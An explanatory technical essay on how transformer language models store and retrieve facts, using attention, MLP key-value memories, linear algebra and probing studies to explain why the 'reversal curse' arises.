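Information about the relation reaches the answer position before information from the subject does. Geva and colleagues suspected that the information arriving from the subject is the attribute itself. To test this, they applied the unembedding to attention's output at the answer position in each layer and counted an extraction when the top-scoring token matched the model's final prediction. They then repeated the test while restricting what the answer position could attend to.

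| What the answer position can read | Prompts with an extraction, GPT-2 XL | Prompts with an extraction, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Only the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Only the last subject token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |

Attention extracts the answer in at least one layer for most prompts, and extraction depends on both the subject and the rest of the prompt. GPT-2 XL still has a 30% extraction rate without the subject, possibly because information about the subject can pass to the words after it in earlier layers and reach the answer position indirectly. MLPs at the answer position also extract the answer, but less often, in 31.3% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 41% in GPT-J.

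Attention heads have to pick the correct attribute out of many higher-ranked candidates in the subject state, rather than just pass on the top one. The correct attribute ranked first after extraction, but in the subject state its average rank was 999.5 in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A few very low-ranked attributes could inflate this average, so the typical rank may be better.

Extraction also depends on the subject state being enriched first. When Geva and colleagues replaced the subject vector that the later attention layers read with one from an early layer, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Doing the same with the other tokens had a weaker effect. A name needs more processing than a word like "owned", which is usable after very little.

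The relation also affects which attention heads read from the subject. Niwa and colleagues compared how each head's attention to the subject changed when they replaced the relation and when they replaced only the year. Replacing the relation shifted attention between heads far more than replacing the year did. They then removed what the most relation-sensitive heads had taken from the subject's last token, and found that the correct predictions depended on it. This is good evidence that the relation controls the readout in models from 2024 and later.

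### Adding up partial answers

The relation only loosely controls which attribute is read out, though. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) examined individual attention heads in Pythia 2.8B and found that the output of many heads depends on either the subject or the relation, but not both.

Their method uses the fact that every component simply adds to the residual stream. Because the unembedding is close to linear, the final score of a word is approximately the sum of what each component contributes to it. For an attention head, this contribution splits further by the position that the head reads. Leaving out some scaling, a head's contribution to the score of word $w$ from position $p$ is

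$$\alpha_p \; u_w \cdot W x_p$$

where $\alpha_p$ is the head's attention weight on that position, $x_p$ is the vector there, $W$ is the linear transformation that the head applies, and $u_w$ is the unembedding's vector for the word.

In the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", the attention heads that Chughtai and colleagues call subject heads attend to the name and raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLPs at the answer position behave roughly like relation heads and raise the scores of countries in general. No single contribution has to determine the answer, because "Italy" gets support from both the subject and the relation.

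Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a hypothetical network that has to recognise multiples of 6. The network can add 1 if a number is divisible by 2, add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and subtract 1.5 in every case. The total is above zero only for multiples of 6, although no part of the network tests for divisibility by 6.

Subject heads tend to specialise. One raises "basketball" but no other sport, while another raises several kinds of facts about countries, such as their cities and currencies. Subject heads also raise attributes that are true of the subject but don't answer the question, such as "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The relation can influence a subject head only by changing how much the head attends to the name.

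The study used a small, hand-written set of facts and counted a model as correct if the answer was among its ten highest-scoring tokens. Its method measures only direct contributions to the output, so it misses components that act by changing what later components do. Chughtai and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia and found similar mechanisms. The results add detail to those of Geva and colleagues rather than contradict them. Some heads select an attribute that fits the relation, while others add any attributes of the subject they can extract, and the sum of these contributions determines the answer.

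The additive account suggests what may go wrong in a reverse query. In "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is", relation heads can still attend to "son" and raise the scores of men's names. But if Pfeiffer's state contains nothing about Cruise, subject heads can't raise his name above the others. The model would then produce a man's name, but Cruise's would be no more likely than another. This would fit Berglund and colleagues' comparison of correct and random names.

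### Associations stored in attention heads

Attention heads can supply attributes as well as move the ones the MLPs supply, because a head also transforms what it reads. A head that reads "iPod" could copy the word or turn it into "Apple". In the second case, part of the association is stored in the head's weights.

Geva and colleagues tested for this by working out which output words each head's weights promote for a given input token. With $E$ as the matrix of token vectors and $W$ as the head's transformation, they computed

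$$G = E^{T} W E$$

Each row of $G$ belongs to an input token, and the row's largest entries correspond to the tokens that the head would promote for that input. At least one head had the correct attribute among its top ten entries for one of the subject's tokens in 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these associations were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network.

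Seven heads in GPT-2 XL each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts. Geva and colleagues describe them as "knowledge hubs", with hundreds of associations encoded in their weights. Many of these associations are more like clues from the form of a name than facts about a particular person. One head links "Sven" to "Swedish" and "Hiro" to "Japanese", which would often give the right nationality even for someone who did not appear in the model's training data.

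Another head links "Chicago" to "Illinois" and also "Illinois" to "Chicago". These are separate entries in $G$, and one can be large without the other being large. Both directions are presumably common in training text, so this doesn't show that the head learned one from the other.

The matrix is only an approximation, because heads in the upper layers read enriched states, not raw token vectors. Even so, MLPs are unlikely to hold all the facts, because the weights of the upper attention layers contain some too. This may be why attention can raise an attribute from a rank of about 1,000 to first place.

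The heads involved in a particular fact can change a lot during training. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed the components that contribute to factual answers in OLMo-7B across 40 training snapshots and in the finished model. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423, out of 1,024. Heads that contributed only to specific answers changed the most. The overlap between the set of these heads in the last snapshot and the set in the finished model was 0.2, on a scale where 1 means identical. More than two thirds of the training took place between those two points, so the low overlap doesn't mean that heads change roles quickly. The MLPs were more stable than the heads.

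MLPs at the answer position can favour the correct answer as well as answers of the right kind. In Niwa and colleagues' experiments, the answer position read the year both directly and through the subject state, and MLPs in the upper layers used it to favour the right team. Most queries used both routes, and their effects added up. Nief and colleagues also found evidence that a model can retrieve newly learned facts at the answer position. A model could therefore still answer correctly when the subject state lacks the attribute, because later layers could supply it if the subject state identifies the entity and their weights contain the association.

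## Why the stored lookup does not run backwards

A model whose weights associate Cruise with Pfeiffer can fail to retrieve Cruise when given Pfeiffer's name. A layer can only apply its weights to the vector that reaches it, and Pfeiffer's name produces a different vector from Cruise's.

### The MLP as a key-value memory

Three years before the enrichment experiments, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea that an MLP is a memory in which each neuron holds a key and its value.

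They studied a model with 16 layers and 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to text that ends in a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and another to text about television shows.

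To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to each one and checked whether the top-scoring word was the word that came next in the text that most strongly activated that value's key. In layers 1 to 10, the two words almost never matched. From layer 11, the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but well above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

A single neuron rarely determines what the layer adds. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not any single neuron's top word. Meng and colleagues therefore treat all the neurons' activations together as the key. The first half of the MLP turns the subject state into a key $k$, and the output matrix $W$ turns the key into a value, $Wk \approx v$. This makes $W$ a linear associative memory, a model that Kohonen and Anderson each proposed in 1972.

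### One fact as a matrix

Kohonen's method, which *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) describes, starts with a matrix of zeros. For each new pair, it adds the outer product of the value and the key, a matrix that contains every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

If all keys have length 1, applying $W$ to one of them gives

$$W k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

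The dot product $k_i \cdot k_j$ measures how much two keys overlap. If they are perpendicular, it is zero and the memory returns exactly $v_j$.

Suppose a memory contains only the fact about Cruise's mother, and treat each name as a single token. Let the keys have three entries and the outputs two:

$$k_{\text{Cruise}} = (1,0,0), \quad k_{\text{Pfeiffer}} = (0,1,0), \quad v_{\text{Cruise}} = (1,0), \quad v_{\text{Pfeiffer}} = (0,1)$$

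Here $k_{\text{Cruise}}$ is the key that forms when the model reads Cruise's name, and $v_{\text{Cruise}}$ is the output direction that raises the score of his name as the next word. The same goes for Pfeiffer. The stored fact is

$$W = v_{\text{Pfeiffer}}\, k_{\text{Cruise}}^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Applying this matrix to Cruise's key gives $(0,1)$, the output direction for Pfeiffer. Applying it to Pfeiffer's key gives $(0,0)$, so this fact contributes nothing to the reverse query.

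Real keys are rarely exactly perpendicular. If Pfeiffer's key is $(0.1, 0.995, 0)$, it overlaps with Cruise's by 0.1, and the output is $(0, 0.1)$. This weakly promotes the name "Pfeiffer", which is already in the question. More overlap would only strengthen that effect, because every output of this matrix is a multiple of $v_{\text{Pfeiffer}}$.

In a memory with many facts, a new key returns a mixture of the stored values. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) calls this fuzzy retrieval. The mixture could include Cruise's name if Cruise is the object of some other fact, such as who starred in *Top Gun*. But his name would then come from the fact about the film, which contains no information about who Pfeiffer's son is.

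To answer the reverse query, the memory needs a second term:

$$W' = v_{\text{Pfeiffer}}\, k_{\text{Cruise}}^{\top} + v_{\text{Cruise}}\, k_{\text{Pfeiffer}}^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now Pfeiffer's original key gives $(1,0)$, the output direction for Cruise.

Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, construct an MLP that works in both directions. It has three neurons for each pair of subject and answer:

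| Key of the neuron | Value of the neuron |
|---|---|
| Subject and relation | Answer |
| Subject and answer | Relation |
| Answer and relation | Subject |

So an MLP can store a fact in both directions, but in this construction the reverse direction uses a separate neuron. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) find signs that models trained in both directions also store the two directions as distinct entries.

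These extra terms take up capacity. As Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove, a matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns can store roughly $d^2$ associations between random vectors, up to logarithmic factors. That is far more than the $d$ perpendicular keys that would fit. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for very large matrices. For every key to give its own value the highest score, $n$ associations need

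$$d^2 > 2n \log n$$

With $d = 1{,}000$, this allows about 46,000 associations. Storing every fact in both directions would double $n$, so each reverse entry takes up additional capacity.

A one-way memory is enough for forward recall. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues define a set of facts as a map from keys to values, which takes "France" to "Paris" but need not take "Paris" to "France". They built MLPs that implement such maps, and a one-layer transformer using them recalled over 99% of the facts. When they swapped in a trained MLP that stored different facts, the transformer gave the new answers without retraining. They had to alter the architecture to get this result, for example by removing the residual connections, so ordinary models may not keep their facts so separate from the rest of the network.

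### Reading the matrix the other way

The forward matrix does contain the information needed to get back to Cruise. Its transpose, which swaps rows and columns, gives

$$W^{\top} v_{\text{Pfeiffer}} = k_{\text{Cruise}}$$

The transpose alone wouldn't answer the reverse query, though. It takes as input the output direction that makes the model produce Pfeiffer's name, whereas reading her name gives the model her key. In the example, the transpose can't multiply that key, because the key has three entries and the transpose accepts two. The transpose also returns the key by which the model recognises Cruise, but producing his name requires $v_{\text{Cruise}}$.

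Some neural networks use their weights in both directions. Kosko's 1988 bidirectional associative memory passes signals between two layers of units, using a weight matrix in one direction and its transpose in the other. Hopfield networks, which Barnfield and colleagues describe as the symmetric case, pair each pattern with itself, so their weights are the same in both directions.

A transformer has no return path for running a stored lookup backwards, from object to subject. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights in one direction and adds the result to the residual stream. Backpropagation uses the transposes of those weights during training to calculate how each weight should change, but the model doesn't use them when it answers a question.

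A forward lookup can still help with a reverse question if the prompt includes the right answer. Given a list of possible sons, a model could look up each man's mother and see which one matches. This might explain why Calderon and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions were easier in reverse for nine models and about equally hard in both directions for the other four. They conclude that the models know the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. But a model with one-way storage could do just as well on these questions, so the result doesn't show a link from the object back to the subject.

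### Nanda's lookup-table argument

In September 2023, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued that the reversal curse was unsurprising given how transformers work. Nanda's argument goes roughly as follows:

- To complete "A is B", a model has to recognise A among all possible inputs and connect it to producing B among all possible outputs. This lookup has to happen at a single token position.
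- Inputs and outputs involve different parts of the model. Inputs are present in early layers and meet the input weights of MLP neurons. Outputs come from the neurons' output weights, are more common in late layers, and leave through the unembedding.
- Names with several tokens add to the difference. To recognise "Tom Cruise", the model detects that the current token is "Cruise" and the previous one was "Tom". To produce it, the model outputs "Tom", and a late attention head then passes on the instruction to output "Cruise".
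- Training on "A is B" therefore strengthens a lookup from A to B. A lookup from B to A would use different parameters, and these receive no training signal.

Nanda compares this to an asymmetric lookup table and could see no reasonable way to make it symmetric.

The claim that retrieval happens at a single position fits causal tracing fairly well, since the last subject token matters most. Nief and colleagues' experiments suggest that some retrieval also happens at the answer position, but those later lookups also work in only one direction.

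The claim about early and late layers is only roughly right. In support of it, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that values predicted the next word only in the upper layers. But the unembedding works poorly on lower layers, and the enrichment experiments found readable attributes in the subject state well before the last layers. Nanda's argument doesn't depend on the layer, because in every layer a neuron compares its input with its key and adds its value, never the reverse.

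Whether names have separate input and output vectors also matters. Many models use tied embeddings, where one matrix both turns tokens into vectors and scores the possible next tokens. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 do this, while larger models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B don't. If separate vectors caused the reversal curse, tying them should prevent it.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analysed a simple model in which each token has a single vector for both roles. The score of $y$ after $x$ is

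$$x^{\top} \Theta\, y$$

where $\Theta$ is a matrix of weights. If each token's vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, this score is just one entry of $\Theta$, and the score for the reverse is another. Training on "$x$ then $y$" raises the first and leaves the second alone. They prove that, with enough dimensions, the reverse fails even if the model has seen every other pair in both orders.

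They extend the result to a one-layer transformer, where the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction but never exceeds that of a uniform guess over the vocabulary in the reverse direction. They also trained a 24-layer model on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in one order only. The weights for the 60 missing directions stayed near zero.

The same result holds for a pretrained model. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) finetuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 on forward facts alone. It got none of the reverse queries right, even though its embeddings are tied.

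The small example shows why tying doesn't help much. If the vectors for Cruise and Pfeiffer overlap by 0.1, giving the stored fact Pfeiffer as input raises the score of her own name by 0.1 and Cruise's by only 0.01. Tied vectors also favour their output role. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) finds that a tied matrix resembles an untied model's output matrix more than its input matrix, because signals from the output dominate early training. And tying affects only the network's input and output, whereas a middle-layer MLP receives a key shaped by several earlier layers.

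Nanda's example puts the lookup in an MLP neuron, but attention heads can hold associations too. Nichani and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can store a set of facts in either place, if that part is large enough. Storing a fact in a head doesn't make the reverse query work, because a head also multiplies what it reads by a matrix in one direction. Zhu and colleagues prove the reversal curse for a one-layer transformer that has attention but no MLP.

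Good evidence supports Nanda's account of how models recognise names. Google DeepMind's *Fact Finding* traced how attention combines the parts of an athlete's name before MLPs look up the sport. Nanda's account of how models produce names is more of an intuition. In any case, the failure doesn't require long names, because it also occurred in Zhu and colleagues' main experiments, where each name was a single token.

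The claim about the training signal is the strongest part of the argument, and it follows from a short calculation. For a single output matrix with fixed keys, one training step on the forward fact changes $W$ by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(v_{\text{Pfeiffer}} - \bar{v})\,k_{\text{Cruise}}^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{v}$ is the average of all output directions, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. Applied to Pfeiffer's key, this becomes

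$$\Delta W\, k_{\text{Pfeiffer}} = \eta\,(k_{\text{Cruise}} \cdot k_{\text{Pfeiffer}})\,(v_{\text{Pfeiffer}} - \bar{v})$$

which is zero if the keys don't overlap.

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) points out that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be expressed in terms of its training examples. The layer's response to Pfeiffer's key is its initial response plus the sum of the updates from each training example, weighted by how much that example's key overlaps with hers. Training can therefore push the response towards Cruise's name only if some examples with keys similar to Pfeiffer's pushed it that way. However, this calculation holds the keys fixed, while real training also changes the layers that produce them.

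### Objects with thousands of subjects

A mother and her son are an unusually easy case for reversal. Thousands of people play basketball, so if $v$ is the output direction for "basketball" and $k_1, \ldots, k_n$ are the players' keys, the stored facts are

$$W = v k_1^{\top} + v k_2^{\top} + \cdots + v k_n^{\top}$$

The forward lookup works for every player. But even if the model could use the transpose, it would get

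$$W^{\top} v = k_1 + k_2 + \cdots + k_n$$

This is a blend of all the players. If the keys of the $n$ players are perpendicular and have length 1, their sum has length $\sqrt{n}$. When the sum is rescaled to length 1, its overlap with each player's key is $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 1,000 players this is about 0.03, no more than the typical overlap between two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A single pointer from "basketball" therefore couldn't identify Michael Jordan or any other player.

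A memory could instead store many weighted outputs for one key. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a matrix that does this for pairs of neighbouring tokens:

$$W_F = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} \log \pi(b \mid a)\; v_b\, k_a^{\top}$$

Here $\pi(b \mid a)$ is the probability that token $b$ follows token $a$. When the keys are nearly perpendicular, token $a$ retrieves a score for every possible next token.

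"Basketball" is very likely after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", but Jordan is only one of many possible answers to "Who plays basketball?" A model that had learned both directions perfectly would still give him a fairly low probability, so that low probability wouldn't be an example of the reversal curse. This is why the proofs by Zhu and colleagues and Ma and colleagues pair each subject with exactly one object. For the same reason, if the model's state for an object doesn't point to a particular subject, that is only surprising when the relation links the object to only one or a few subjects.

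### What training could build

The algebra shows that one stored entry, $v_{\text{Pfeiffer}} k_{\text{Cruise}}^{\top}$, doesn't supply its own reverse. Training might still create the reverse entry from something other than reversed facts, since the algebra doesn't rule that out.

Ma and colleagues found another way to create it, by adding statements that map a name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They call this an identity bridge. Their proof is for a one-layer transformer in which gradient descent favours weight matrices with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). This norm tends to be low when a matrix's rows are similar.

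A simplified version with one couple shows the idea. Let the columns stand for Alice and Bob as inputs and the rows for Alice and Bob as outputs, and let $r$ be the reverse link from Bob to Alice. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" alone, and then with the identity statements added, gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & r \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & r \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

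The nuclear norm of the first matrix is $1 + r$ (for $r \geq 0$), so it is smallest when there is no reverse link. The norm of the second is 2.24 at $r = 0$ and falls to its minimum of 2 at $r = 1$. The matrix with the smallest norm that fits the identity statements therefore also contains the reverse link, although that link appears in no training example. The relation in the query then has to determine which of the two names the model outputs.

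The results with a pretrained model were less complete. Ma and colleagues finetuned the same Llama model on 100 invented couples, and with the bridge it answered up to about half of the reverse queries. The plain form of the bridge failed. Only the form "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" worked, and it worked best with each forward fact repeated six times. This sentence is arguably close to the reverse fact, with a description in place of Bob's name, but the model still has to connect that description to Bob by itself.

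Accuracy fell as the names got longer, from nearly 100% for one-token names (numbers such as "34") to about 50% for ordinary two-token names and 10% for three-token names. Long names therefore seem to make the reversal curse harder to overcome, although they don't cause it. This fits Nanda's point about recognising and producing long names.

Nanda's doubt that symmetry could be implemented at all was therefore too strong. Someone replying to the thread suggested giving two equivalent names opposite vectors, so that multiplying either by −1 gives the other, but noted that this fails for three equivalent names. Ma and colleagues' proof avoids the problem by giving opposite vectors to the relations ("husband" and "wife") instead of the names. Transformers can also learn reversal over abstract concepts. Nanda expected training on reversed text to work too, but thought it would leave unanswered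 why models don't generalise from one direction.

A model may also store facts in some form other than an outer product. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects. When the models could adjust the subjects' input vectors, each vector came to contain all of that subject's attributes, and the MLP learned to select the attribute that matched the relation. The researchers then froze the MLP, drew up new facts and rewrote the subject vectors to match. The models recalled a substantial share of the new facts without retraining, which would not have been possible if the MLP had memorised the old ones.

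In such a model, the fact about Cruise's mother is part of Cruise's vector, and a question about Pfeiffer doesn't retrieve that vector. The model would have to search all the names for one whose vector contains Pfeiffer. The unembedding compares a vector with every token at once, but in Ravfogel and colleagues' models it uses separate output vectors, which needn't contain the same information as the input vectors. With tied embeddings, such a search might be possible for one-token names, although Llama-3.2's failure suggests that finetuning on forward facts doesn't produce it for ordinary names.

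## What probes read from the subject's state and from the object's state

If the account so far is right, the state at the end of "Tom Cruise" leads to his mother's name, but the state at the end of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" contains nothing that leads back to him. Researchers can test what a state contains with a probe, a small classifier or linear map trained to predict one piece of information from the state. For example, to find out whether a model's states for people contain their native languages, they would run the model on a few hundred names, save the vector at the last token of each, and train the probe to predict the person's language from that vector. They would then test the probe on new people. The model's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained.

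### How probes mislead

A probe can memorise its training examples. A linear probe on vectors with 4,096 entries can fit any labels for up to 4,096 people, even randomly assigned mothers, as long as the people's vectors are linearly independent. Its accuracy on the people it trained on is therefore no evidence about the model, and it has to be tested on different people. Researchers can also use a control task, in which they train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it does almost as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels probably comes from the probe's own learning rather than from information in the model's state.

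A probe can also score well by guessing. If 60% of the people speak English, a probe that always answers "English" is right 60% of the time, so researchers need to compare a probe's accuracy with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

Even a probe that works on people it wasn't trained on shows only that the information is present. As with causal tracing, researchers have to change the state to find out whether the model's answer depends on it.

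### Linear maps from subject to object

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how much of the forward lookup a single linear map can reproduce. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", they looked for a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ such that

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the subject state in some middle layer, and $o$ is the last-layer vector at the answer position. The researchers computed $W$ without training it. For each of eight example subjects, they calculated how much a slight change in each entry of $s$ changes each entry of $o$, then averaged the eight resulting matrices to get $W$. $W$ tends to underestimate the size of the changes, and the number $\beta$ corrects for this. With no training there is little room for memorising, although the researchers did choose the best layer for each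 relation.

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested a linear map from the subject's state to the object's on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J and only on facts that the model gets right. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same first token as the full model for most subjects. It did much worse when applied to the subject's initial token vector, before the early layers had processed the name. This fits the evidence that those layers add the subject's attributes.

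To check that the model uses what the map reads, they ran the map backwards. GPT-J predicts "trumpet" after "Miles Davis plays the" and "guitar" when the musician is Cat Stevens. Let $o$ be the vector that produces "trumpet" and $o'$ the one that produces "guitar". With $\beta = 1$, the change to Davis's state that should produce "guitar" is

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

In practice they used an approximate inverse that keeps only the largest components of $W$, because small ones can dominate the result. They added the change to Davis's state, let the model continue and counted a success if "guitar" became the top prediction. For almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the map had matched the model's own answers. Across relations, the two rates had a correlation of 0.84.

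The inverted map gives a change that makes Davis's state lead to "guitar". Any guitarist's state would do the same, so the map doesn't identify a person and isn't the missing reverse lookup. It also has the same limits as the transpose of a stored fact: the model never uses it, and it starts from the vector for producing "guitar", not the one for reading it.

The method fails on some facts that the model can recall. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its predictions more than 6% of the time. Most of the worst results came from relations whose answers are names of people or companies. The researchers suggest that there may be too many such names for a model to encode linearly in one layer.

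A mother's name is an answer of this kind. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The linear map matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time for a country's capital but only 7.5% of the time for a person's father. The rates for mothers and chief executives were also among the lowest.

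Rohweder and colleagues could largely predict how well the linear map works for each relation without using the relation itself. They gave the model neutral prompts of the form "[name] is known for", calculated which words the name's state promotes, and looked up the rank of the answer to the relation being tested. Across 28 relations, this rank and the map's success had a rank correlation of 0.74. So the maps seem to work when the answer is among the things the model readily associates with the name. When the model wrote freely about an entity, it mentioned a city's country 96% of the time and a person's mother 10% of the time. The maps still did worse on parents than this pattern predicts, by 38 percentage points for fathers and 30 for mothers. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of relations with hundreds of nearly unique answers.

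Their results also show two ways names can make a probe's results misleading. First, these methods usually score only the first token of an answer, and 61% of the mothers' names in the dataset share their first token with another mother's name, so a map may produce the right first token without identifying the right woman. Second, models confuse people who share a surname. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top words included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel. Mary Lee Pfeiffer would be a risky test case for the same reason, because an actress with the same surname is far more famous.

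### Trained probes on more facts

Ravfogel and colleagues used larger, trained probes on five pretrained models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-14B. For each relation and layer, they trained a linear map from the subject state to the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. The map had rank 512, so it reduced the state to 512 numbers before producing its output. They trained it on 80% of the subjects and tested it on the other 20% by ranking the correct token against the model's whole vocabulary.

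The table gives the mean reciprocal rank in the best layer, averaged over the five models. A correct token ranked first counts as 1, second as 1/2 and tenth as 1/10.

| Category | Entities | Relations | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 866 | 7 | 0.69 |
| Companies | 1,312 | 6 | 0.58 |
| Buildings | 1,662 | 9 | 0.56 |
| Programming languages | 328 | 8 | 0.55 |
| Films | 442 | 12 | 0.44 |

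For people, the probes ranked the correct token first 58% to 66% of the time, depending on the model. They usually worked best between halfway and four-fifths of the way through the network. Probes on the initial token vectors already scored 0.44 for people, presumably because a name hints at gender and country and because some answers are common. In a second test, which used facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that three of the models knew, the probes ranked the correct token first for 53% to 55% of facts, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. The rate was about 85% for the languages a person speaks and 30% to 40% for places of birth.

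These results are good evidence that subject states contain many attributes that a linear map can read. They are less informative about mothers. The seven relations for people were century, city and country of birth, gender, language, occupation and religion, and for each of these many people share an answer. A probe can therefore learn how "France" is represented from its training subjects and recognise it in new ones. It can't do this for a mother's name that first appears in the test. Ravfogel and colleagues originally collected parents' names too, but the final set doesn't include them. They also changed nothing in the pretrained models' states, and they describe this part of their evidence as correlational.

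Their small one-layer models are closer to the case of Cruise and Pfeiffer, because no two subjects in their random facts shared an answer to the same question. Linear maps still read the attributes of new subjects from their input vectors almost perfectly, provided the vectors were large enough. When the researchers froze the input vectors at random values, the models could still learn the facts with other weights, but the probes' accuracy fell to chance because the frozen vectors held no facts. A linear probe can therefore find one-to-one facts in vectors that encode them.

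### Whether the name alone is enough

An attribute may become readable only some way into a sentence, after the model has processed other facts about the person. In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li tested this on invented biographies like those in their reversal experiments. After the name, each gave six facts in a fixed order: birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. After training a model on them, the researchers placed a probe just before each fact and tried to read all six from the model's last layer. (The probe was not purely linear, since they also allowed a small adjustment to the token vectors.)

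When the model had seen only one biography per person, the probe could read the employer about 2% of the time, barely better than guessing. Accuracy stayed that low until the word directly before the employer, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had memorised the text, but it retrieved the employer from everything that came before rather than from the name alone. In effect, it had learned that the person who was born on October 2, 1996 and studied at MIT works at Meta.

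Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the training text. They also finetuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half, to see whether the models could use the facts they had learned.

| Biographies in training | Employer readable before any of the six facts | Questions answered correctly (all six facts) |
|---|---|---|
| One per person | about 2% | 9.7% |
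| Five wordings, same order | 5.5% | 41% |
| Five wordings, shuffled order | 99.9% | 96.6% |

When the training text varies in wording and order, the model links the employer to the person's name and can answer questions that give only the name. The earliest probe reads the model's state a few words after the name, at a point like "was born on", but those words contain no facts about the person. The low scores in the first row also serve as a control. The probe can't simply have memorised the answers, because the same kind of probe with the same labels failed on one model and succeeded on another.

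Models look a fact up from the subject only if training has linked the fact to the subject's name. A model can recite a fact perfectly without that link, and whether the link forms depends on what came between the name and the fact in the training text. In the shuffled biographies, the employer sometimes came soon after the name, so the model had to predict it mostly from the name. If the person's name always comes first, no such text links an employer or a mother back to the person.

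### An object that follows its subject

In "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the causal mask stops the model from using later words when it processes "Cruise". If a probe reads Pfeiffer's name there, the name must have come from the model's weights. But if a probe reads Cruise's name at "Pfeiffer", attention could have copied it from a few words earlier.

Models carry information forward in this way. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave 10,000 prompts to Qwen3-32B, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each character's sentences implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery, without naming it. The researchers saved the vector at the end of every sentence and trained a probe to predict the traits of all the characters described so far. It identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high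 accuracy. The traits of earlier characters were harder to identify, except for the first character's.

Their probe combined four linear classifiers and learned which to rely on for each character at each position. One classifier specialised in the current character and another in the previous one. The weights of these two correlated at only 0.11, so the model encodes "this character is brave" quite differently from "the previous character was brave".

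The model used the copied information for some questions and ignored it for others. In one test, it read a list of sentences like "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and had to say whether anyone was tall. Bogdan and Lindsey took a version in which Alice wasn't tall and patched in vectors from a version in which she was. Patching Alice's sentence shifted the model towards "yes", but patching Bob's had virtually no effect, even though a probe can read Alice's trait there. The result was the same when the model had to name the tall character. But patching Bob's sentence did change the answer when the question was who came after Alice.

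Suppose a probe finds "Cruise" at the end of "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer". If the sentence named another actor as her son, the probe would presumably find that actor instead. It would be reading the name from the prompt, so its success would not be evidence of what the model has stored.

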